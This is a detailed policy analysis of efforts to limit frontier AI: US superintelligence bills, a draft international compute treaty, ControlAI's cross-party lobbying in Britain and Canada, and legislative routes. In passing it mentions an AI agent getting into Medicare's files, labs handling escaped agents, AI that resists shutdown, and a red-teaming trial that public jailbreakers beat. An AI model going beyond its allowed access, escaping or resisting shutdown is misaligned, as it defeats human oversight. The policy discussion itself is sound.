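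The bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and in November both versions were still in committee. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the bill's measures at the top of their agenda from the first day. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again, and Trump could still veto it.

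### A draft treaty

A ban in one country would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if both countries stopped. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. They have written the full text of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

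The draft sets two limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

The upper limit is a tenth of the trigger for the Sanders–Casar pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could continue to use existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories as well as OpenAI.

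The treaty would also restrict research. A limit on computation gradually stops working if engineers find ways to get better models from the same computation, so the draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This ban is the hardest part of the draft for a democracy to accept because, unlike counting chips, enforcing it would require the government to examine people's work and decide which ideas they may pursue.

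Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, investors would lose money, and authoritarian governments could benefit in some ways. They think all of this is better than a 10 percent chance of extinction. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, and include a plan for building up to the full agreement in stages.

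A legislator could base a resolution on the red lines call, which has many eminent supporters and a deadline but no operative text. The draft treaty has no government behind it, but its detailed rules could help the legislator find out what enforcement would involve. Legislators could also support the early steps of the staged plan without accepting the whole treaty. Colleagues who agree only to those steps should know that some of their allies want to go much further, because opponents will point this out.

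### When a limit should end

Most proposals to limit AI would make the limits temporary, but few explain how to tell when they should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a model in earlier agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specified conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early.

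Governments that sign an AI agreement must agree on why they are imposing limits, because they will expect to lift them one day and will need to know when. A government that fears rogue AI would wait for better methods of control, while one that fears unemployment would wait until workers had help. Coalitions of legislators face the same problem. A vague purpose makes it easier to collect signatures, but the signers may disagree as soon as someone proposes lifting the limits.

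Finke compares seven ways to handle the end of a cap on training computation, judging them by how well they track the risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether treaties have used them before. A fixed end date is familiar and easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and developers may spend the last months preparing to race. If the cap ends after a period without AI incidents, someone who wants the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose. Evidence of progress in safety and preparedness tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

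One experiment Finke describes shows how such evidence can mislead. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too early.

Finke's own proposal is to choose the conditions later. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about four months.

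Drafters should also ask who gains if nobody can agree. Under Finke's plan, the cap lapses without agreement, so a government that wants to race can refuse every proposal. S. 2938 has a similar weakness, because its testing programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The Sanders–Casar pause instead continues until the new department is ready. A Senate that never confirmed the department's leaders might prolong the pause indefinitely, while a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. In both cases, the length of the pause would depend on staffing and have little to do with whether AI had become safer.

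### Definitions, thresholds and lost benefits

Critics of a ban argue that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to outlaw it. The sponsors' drafting gives this argument some support. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An opponent could have argued that chatbots already on sale met this test. By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed humans across most domains, which is narrower but still leaves open which domains count and which humans are the standard. S. 2938 uses a different definition, based partly on long-term autonomous operation.

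The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has replied, in the version of his argument given by Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert judgement, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act. This works well for licensing, where a company can ask the regulator before it starts, but less well for prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids. Drafters could solve much of this problem by naming superintelligence as the danger and attaching the penalties to something measurable. The treaty by Scher and colleagues does this with its limits on operations and chips, though it also covers many harmless projects.

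The Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for all AI adds a political problem to the legal one. Common Dreams reported that Trump told the UN, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." With the term used this way, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including the AI in spam filters and medical scanners. Supporters may do better to describe what they want to prohibit, such as AI that people could not shut down, and leave the disputed word to the definitions clause.

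Thresholds go out of date as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, and would fall below the draft treaty's limit soon afterwards. The treaty therefore restricts research and lets its members change the thresholds. The Sanders–Casar bill relies on yearly adjustments by the department, whereas S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that takes effect only if Congress approves. Yearly adjustment is faster, but a secretary who opposed restraint could use it to raise the threshold until it covered nothing. A legislature could let officials tighten the threshold on their own but require a vote before they loosen it.

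Finke suggests that governments could avoid the problem by restricting abilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help. But nobody yet has a test for such abilities that a determined developer could not manipulate.

The loss of AI's benefits is harder to address through drafting. Suppose AI would save two million lives a year and a five-year pause would lose all of them, for a total of ten million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by an eighth of one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who take extinction seriously are willing to accept large losses. If a pause merely moves the work to a less careful country, however, the risk may not fall at all, and the ten million deaths would have no offsetting benefit. A legislator who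 asks for a pause therefore has to explain how it would lower the risk. Good exit conditions also help, because they limit the losses by ending the pause once the risk has fallen.

### Support so far

Compulsory testing is the strongest of these demands to have sponsors from both parties in the US Senate. It is therefore a reasonable first request for a legislator without a majority, although someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may think it far too little.

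| Demand | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Law in California and the EU; White House steps towards a hotline with China |
| Compulsory testing | Hawley and Blumenthal; Amodei, for embedded evaluators |
| Duties above a threshold | Law in the EU, at 10²⁵ operations |
| Red lines | More than 200 prominent signatories of the 2025 call |
| Moratorium | Sanders, Casar and Ansari; Hassabis, if everyone else pauses |
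| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar and Ansari; some AI company employees; tens of thousands of signatories in 2025, for a conditional ban |

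## Building a cross-party group

Ministers can easily ignore one legislator who worries about superintelligence. A group with members in several parties is harder to dismiss as partisan, and it will still have allies in office after an election changes the government. Organisers usually build such a group by making a small request first and more demanding ones later.

### The first supporters

The nonprofit ControlAI, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has worked this way in Britain since December 2024. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes five steps. The campaign writes to legislators it has never met, briefs those who reply, asks them to sign a short text, asks them to speak publicly in their own words, and finally asks them to seek a debate, an amendment or a bill.

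The first few names affect who joins later. If they all come from one party, members of other parties will assume the cause belongs to that party, so an organiser should wait for supporters from several parties before publishing a list. The names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, Lord Browne, a Labour former defence secretary, and Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru. Former ministers are especially useful because they reassure cautious colleagues that the request is respectable.

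Briefing legislators one at a time is slow, but it lets them ask elementary questions in private. Many need to ask such questions. According to Andrea's (2026) summary of ControlAI's impact report, the campaign often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks. García Martínez briefed over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, roughly three a week, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A colleague joined her for most of these briefings, and she held eight more meetings with staff alone.

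A field experiment offers some guidance on what to put in the first message. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, gave expert information or did neither, and tracked engagement, such as clicks on links. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by more than 30 percent compared with the plain email, with no clear difference between the two. An organiser can therefore lead with an incident, such as the OpenAI agent in Medicare's files, without losing the legislators who prefer evidence.

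However, the experiment measured interest, not support. A click may come from an assistant, or from a legislator who reads the material and disagrees with it. A 30 percent increase can also be small in absolute terms. If 10 in 100 offices would respond to a plain email, 13 would respond to a better one. National legislators who hear that AI could kill everyone may react differently from state legislators reading about AI policy in general.

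### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began its work with UK legislators with no parliamentary contacts and about three full-time staff. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last asks the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". This wording makes it easier for legislators with different views to sign. Those who are unsure about extinction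 can still agree that eminent people have warned of it, those who like technology can point to the praise for medical AI, and Labour members can sign without opposing a Labour government, because the text only asks it to keep a promise.

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). The peer who opened the second debate thanked ControlAI for its support and said he was "no Luddite" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). A debate takes members a few hours and puts their views on the record, so it is a natural next request to make of members who have already given a signature.

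Sponsoring an amendment takes more commitment because sponsors have to defend particular legal powers. On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also require the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

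On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill is much tougher than the statement. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. This definition avoids having to specify what it means to exceed humans "across most domains", a question that troubled the American drafters. But a court would still have to judge what a system could do to the armed forces before it had been built.

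The draft therefore also covers what it calls precursors, meaning resources, skills and research that bring superintelligence closer:

- Major suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own.
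- Nobody could pursue AI research in which AI systems set the aims or methods without a person's approval before each important stage.

An individual who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. The draft treats a material improvement in one of the listed skills as a sign of substantial risk, and a model that gets better at writing software will often get better at breaking into it. Ordinary commercial progress could therefore expose a developer to prosecution, unless the regulations on precautions made clear what was safe.

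Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement in 2027. The signers included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

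The government had already refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. Private members' bills very rarely become law without the government's help, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Such a bill mostly serves to publicise a demand and show ministers a detailed draft.

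### Does half of everyone briefed really sign?

ControlAI says that about one in two UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. lgonza puts the rate at 48.5 percent. A reader who divided the 125 signatories by the campaign's 160 or so meetings would get a much higher figure:

125 ÷ 160 ≈ 78 percent.

This figure is too high because some legislators signed by email or before their meeting. The 48.5 percent rate excludes them and counts only legislators who did not already support the cause. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 probably came some other way. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails that constituents sent through the campaign's tools. Some of the other legislators may have signed because a colleague did, in which case publishing the names helped.

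The rate applies only to legislators who accepted a meeting. ControlAI wrote to all UK lawmakers at the start, and those who replied were probably more curious or worried than the rest. Suppose a campaign writes to 1,000 legislators, 100 agree to meet and 50 of them sign. Its conversion rate is 50 percent, but only 5 percent of the legislators it wrote to have signed, and the next 100 it meets may be much less receptive. The 93 signatories at Westminster made up between 6 and 7 percent of Parliament, which has 650 members in the Commons and around 800 in the Lords.

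The rate also cannot show how many legislators would have come to the same view anyway. ControlAI could have tested this by briefing willing legislators in random order and comparing those already briefed with those still waiting. lgonza argues that the campaign must have been a major cause, because legislators in no other country had spoken out about extinction in such numbers. That is fair evidence, but Britain also differs from other countries in other ways. It hosted the 2023 summit at which governments first jointly acknowledged catastrophic AI risks, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is one of the best-known in the world.

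### Two assessments of the same work

ControlAI's impact report counts activity, unlike lgonza's evaluation, which uses many of the same facts. Andrea writes that by January 2026 the campaign had briefed over 200 parliamentarians in several countries, gained more than 110 supporters in the UK and helped bring about the two Lords debates. More than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. Andrea concludes that the campaign has "proven" that direct engagement works. The figures show that a small team can reach many legislators and win signatures, but a campaign could do all this without changing government policy.

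lgonza compares the speed of recruitment with eight other campaigns. At about 94 legislators a year, or 31 for each member of staff working on Parliament, ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient of the nine. The evaluation is not fully independent. It comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and could comment on the draft. lgonza discloses all this and invites criticism.

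The ranking depends heavily on whom one counts. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while two of the fastest rival campaigns recruited only MPs. Devolved members cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. A comparison of MPs alone, calculated from the figures in the evaluation, is less flattering:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
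| ControlAI, on superintelligence | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

On this measure ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour, not twice as fast, and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. It still did well for a campaign on an unfamiliar subject. Before the People's Pledge began, polls already showed 61 percent support for a referendum. The Big Ask had around 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 allied organisations, and MPs supported it by signing a motion, which is a small commitment. lgonza found only one sitting legislator in the world, US Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk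 before ControlAI started.

The Big Ask and the People's Pledge had built support both in Parliament and among the public. A climate bill entered the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began and became law in 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum that took Britain out of the EU. lgonza acknowledges that many campaigns gather signatures but stall before changing policy.

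### Did the signatures change policy?

In December 2025, a year into the campaign, a junior minister told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but stressed how uncertain it was (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, another minister pointed to a forthcoming bill on "regulation for growth", which the minister hoped would help Britain seize AI's opportunities (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). After more than 18 months of briefings, the government was still offering something quite different from what the signatories requested.

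One likely reason is that the campaign spent most of its time with legislators outside the government. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, according to lgonza, and ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. These numbers do not measure influence directly, because the two sides used different channels, and ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. But supporters of restraint had few recorded meetings with the ministers who set the Commons timetable.

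Burnham became prime minister in July and gave his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, welcomed this in an interview for Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* At the end of November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI came closer to improving itself without human involvement. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

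The September letter had asked for a G20 initiative, so its signers got part of what they wanted within three months. It is hard to tell whether they caused it, because other events would probably have moved the prime minister to act even if he had never heard of ControlAI. Burnham cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an AI-assisted cyberattack had disrupted the work and pensions ministry the week before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes him as saying that the growth in AI's political importance since July had been "unbelievable".

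The coalition may still have affected what Burnham chose to do. Sobel had publicly argued for putting AI on the G20 agenda, and more than 70 colleagues had supported the idea, so Burnham knew it would be popular with part of Parliament. But his plan differs from theirs, and he has not proposed to ban superintelligence. He wants human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and has asked companies to cooperate with the institute. In the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he speaks of human control "at every level" of development, which would allow much of the research that Sobel's bill would forbid.

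Influence of this kind is difficult to prove, and a campaign has every reason to claim it. Stronger evidence would be a written commitment that ministers had refused before the campaign, accepted after it, and could trace to a request from legislators. The promise of binding regulation would meet part of that standard if the government turned it into a bill. It would also be a good sign if the shutdown powers in Sobel's amendment appeared in a government text, because they are specific enough to recognise.

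### Canada

ControlAI used the same method in Canada with one staff member, who met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea credits the campaign with a series of parliamentary committee hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which had begun by January 2026, before any large public statement. In June, more than 30 MPs and senators backed an international ban on superintelligence under the slogan "trust but verify".

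That is just under 7 percent of the 448 seats in the two chambers, about the same share as signed ControlAI's statement at Westminster. But the Canadian signers committed to more, because the British statement asks for regulation and doesn't mention a ban. If all the Canadian signers were among the roughly 100 lawmakers the campaign met, about three in ten of those lawmakers signed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The stronger request may have put some lawmakers off, but the two counts were made too differently to establish this. The slogan also answers the common objection that Canada would have to rely on another country's word.

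In a hearing, unlike a debate, members can question experts at length and put the answers on record before taking a position. But hearings persuade undecided members only if the witnesses disagree with one another. The witnesses Andrea names include two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. All of them favour strong limits. A committee chair who wanted the government to take the committee's report seriously would also call witnesses from AI companies, as well as economists who expect large benefits, and ask each side to answer the other.

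### How groups fail

A group dominated by one party can lose its influence when that party loses an election. The Conservative Environment Network, which encourages Conservatives to support environmental protection, took about 15 years to build and had more than 130 MPs at its peak. After the Conservatives lost the 2024 election, it had 49.

ControlAI's support is broader, but less balanced than "cross-party" suggests. Of the 44 MPs on its list, 25 were elected for Labour, three for the Conservatives and one for the Liberal Democrats. Most of the others come from the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, and none was elected for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Most of the campaign's Conservative supporters sit in the Lords. This can work under a Labour government, but after a change of government the group might have few supporters among the new ministers. Its organisers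 would benefit from recruiting more MPs on the right before then, perhaps with Sobel's argument that Britain cannot be sovereign if it cannot shut AI down.

A group can also depend too heavily on one campaign. ControlAI wrote the British statement and the draft bill, contributed to the amendment, supported a Lords debate and published the letter to Burnham. This saved legislators a great deal of work, since few have staff who could draft a bill on AI. But if the campaign ran out of money or lost credibility, the legislators would be left with no research or organisation of their own. Opponents can portray them as a lobby's mouthpieces. Members could reduce this risk by electing their own officers and taking briefings from several organisations, including some that oppose a ban. A lawyer not paid by the campaign should also check any text it gives them.

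The remaining weakness is that ControlAI's statement does not commit its signatories to a ban, a threshold or a vote, and "binding regulation" could mean anything from a duty to report incidents to Sobel's life sentences. Berger told Ahmed that she would consider it a success if Britain invested heavily in its own AI and formally recognised superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. Another signatory might think that Britain should not join the race at all. Both can support the statement, but they could disagree as soon as a minister offered money for British laboratories and a weak safety law.

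Support shrank as the requests became more specific. The statement had 125 signatories, the letter supporting a ban had more than 70, and the shutdown amendment had 11 co-sponsors. Procedure explains some of this drop, since devolved members could not co-sponsor an amendment, peers could not co-sponsor one in the Commons, and an amendment does not need many names. Even so, a minister deciding whether to resist will estimate how many MPs would vote against the government, and that number is probably closer to 11 than to 125.

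An organiser could offer legislators two texts to sign. The first would be a general statement that almost anyone concerned about AI could support. The second would be a pledge to vote for one named measure, such as compulsory testing before release, even if party leaders objected. Fewer legislators would sign the pledge, and the organiser might be embarrassed to publish such a short list, but could use it to see which colleagues to count on in a division and which still needed persuading.

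## Getting a commitment through a legislature

An organiser who knows which colleagues will vote for a measure still has to choose how to bring it to a vote. Routes that end in a law companies must obey are usually slower and fail more often than those that end in a text ministers can ignore.

### The routes and their odds

| Route | Legal force | Speed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill | Full | Months, once ministers introduce it | High in Britain, if ministers want it |
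| Member's own bill | Full | A session or longer | Under 2% in Congress; about 1 in 10 in a good session at Westminster |
| Amendment to a bill that must pass | Full | Follows the main bill | Fair, if party leaders agree |
| Budget condition | Binds public spending, usually for a year | Yearly | Fair, if party leaders agree |
| Reporting duty | Binds whoever has to report | Follows the bill that carries it | Good, as a compromise |
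| Non-binding resolution | None | Weeks to months | Good, if the wording is mild |
| Committee inquiry | Can demand evidence | Can start within weeks | High, if the chair agrees |

The odds for members' own bills are based on counts of past bills, while the other odds are rough judgements. At Westminster, about seven to 24 private members' bills have become law in each recent session, out of well over a hundred introduced. Twenty MPs chosen by ballot get priority on the few Fridays set aside for these bills, and opponents can block a bill by talking until time runs out. Most that pass are short and have ministers' support, which Sobel's bill lacks.

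Members of Congress had introduced about 16,000 bills in less than two years when Sanders and Casar introduced their two, judging by the bills' sequential numbers. The previous Congress introduced a similar number and enacted 274 laws, or about 1.7 percent. That rate understates members' success, because leaders often fold the text of small bills into large ones. A legislator who has a good clause but no prospect of a separate vote on it should try to add it to a larger bill.

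Spending laws can also set policy. Since 2011, Congress has used them to bar NASA from working directly with China's government without special clearance, which shows that a budget condition can affect foreign relations. A similar condition could stop federal agencies from buying AI models from developers who refuse outside tests. It would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government, and Congress would have to renew it every year.

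A government that defeats a stronger demand will often accept a reporting duty instead. In 2025, the House of Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they train on, and the Commons removed the requirement each time. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act instead required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months. This was a small gain after months of conflict, but a report with a legal deadline gives members a fixed date for reopening the argument.

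### What an inquiry can extract

An inquiry does not need a majority in the chamber. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for AI legislation in September 2026, and the Commons business committee scheduled a hearing for 13 October. Ministers are expected to answer a committee's recommendations within two months, though they can reject all of them.

Companies are harder to influence than ministers. Commons committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but the House has not fined anyone for refusing since the seventeenth century, and committees cannot compel people who are abroad to attend. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The committee then learned that the founder of a software firm suing Facebook was visiting London with internal Facebook papers. It ordered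 him to hand them over and published about 250 pages. A committee that wants to know how a laboratory handles escaped agents could likewise learn more from former employees and business partners in Britain than from a chief executive in California.

American committees can issue subpoenas, and ignoring one is a crime, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. They can also get records from the government. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, but supporters of export controls now had a specific figure to cite.

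House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. The companies can decline, and even with a subpoena a committee mostly obtains testimony and existing records, so a permanent duty to report would need a statute.

### The European Parliament's resolution

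In November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The members want the EU to take a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

The resolution does not bind any government or company. It is an own-initiative report, according to Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi*. In such reports, members of the Parliament choose the subject themselves instead of amending a proposal from the Commission. Under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, the Commission should reply in writing within three months to any specific requests. It may decline to act, and any talks would still need the Council's authorisation.

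Some of the 405 members who voted for the text may not have supported an AI non-proliferation treaty. Most of the text concerns other matters, according to a summary by the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană, such as how EU institutions use AI, how AI affects elections, and whether the Parliament should have its own AI observatory. A member who cared only about elections had good reason to vote for it.

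The nuclear model is also awkward for Europe. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. A literal copy of the treaty would leave frontier AI to the United States and China and forbid Europeans from building their own. Yet the same resolution asks the EU to expand European AI technology and achieve "strategic autonomy". Supporters who want to use the resolution should say which parts of the nuclear treaty they mean, perhaps the inspections.

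The Parliament can go further by formally asking the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Such a request needs a majority of all members, which is 361 of 720 seats and fewer than the 405 votes this resolution received. Members could use it to seek compulsory outside testing of frontier models, though some of the 405 would probably not support that.

The European Parliament partly loosened the AI Act in a binding vote earlier in 2026. Members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 and to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to SGGP's *Nghị viện châu Âu thông qua sửa đổi luật về AI*. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, so the delay doesn't prove that members oppose limits on frontier systems. But a government trying to judge how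 much the Parliament would give up for safety will learn more from a vote that changed companies' obligations than from a nonbinding one.

### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

The American bill with the best claim to be a compromise began as the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. A single 269-page bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier systems became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

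The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and let independent verifiers check their work. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach. AI developers could favour lenient verifiers, just as banks took their mortgage bonds to lenient rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill's value would therefore depend heavily on how willing officials were to revoke licences. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

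The most disputed clause concerns preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Section 9(b) of the July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies would get one set of rules in exchange for accepting federal oversight.

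The November elections changed each sponsor's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would set minimum federal rules and let states keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

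Trahan's and Obernolte's positions fit Putnam's account of bargaining. In July, Trahan's alternative to a weak bill was probably no bill. Now she can wait a few weeks and write a bill as part of the majority, so she has little reason to accept the July terms. Obernolte therefore has a strong reason to hurry.

Waiting is still risky. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto if every member voted. A stricter FRONTIER Act that loses Obernolte's support may be harder to enact than the one he co-wrote. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

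Democratic control makes hearings almost certain and a congressional override of strict state laws unlikely. It does much less to help a safety bill become law. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is useful to organisers because it has co-chairs from both parties and already has more than two dozen members. If its Republicans will commit to a specific bill text, sponsors can find out before January whether they need to soften it.

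### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades. The 2027 bill includes a pay rise for troops, which makes it hard to veto. Lawmakers from both parties have tried to add limits on chip exports to China to it. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, as of 23 November a proposed Senate amendment would have banned the export of some of the most powerful chips, while the version passed by the House had nothing comparable. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding restrictions to the final text.

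One candidate is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January. The bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports, and Congress could block an export by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would probably need enough votes to override him if he supported the export. The updated version would instead permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

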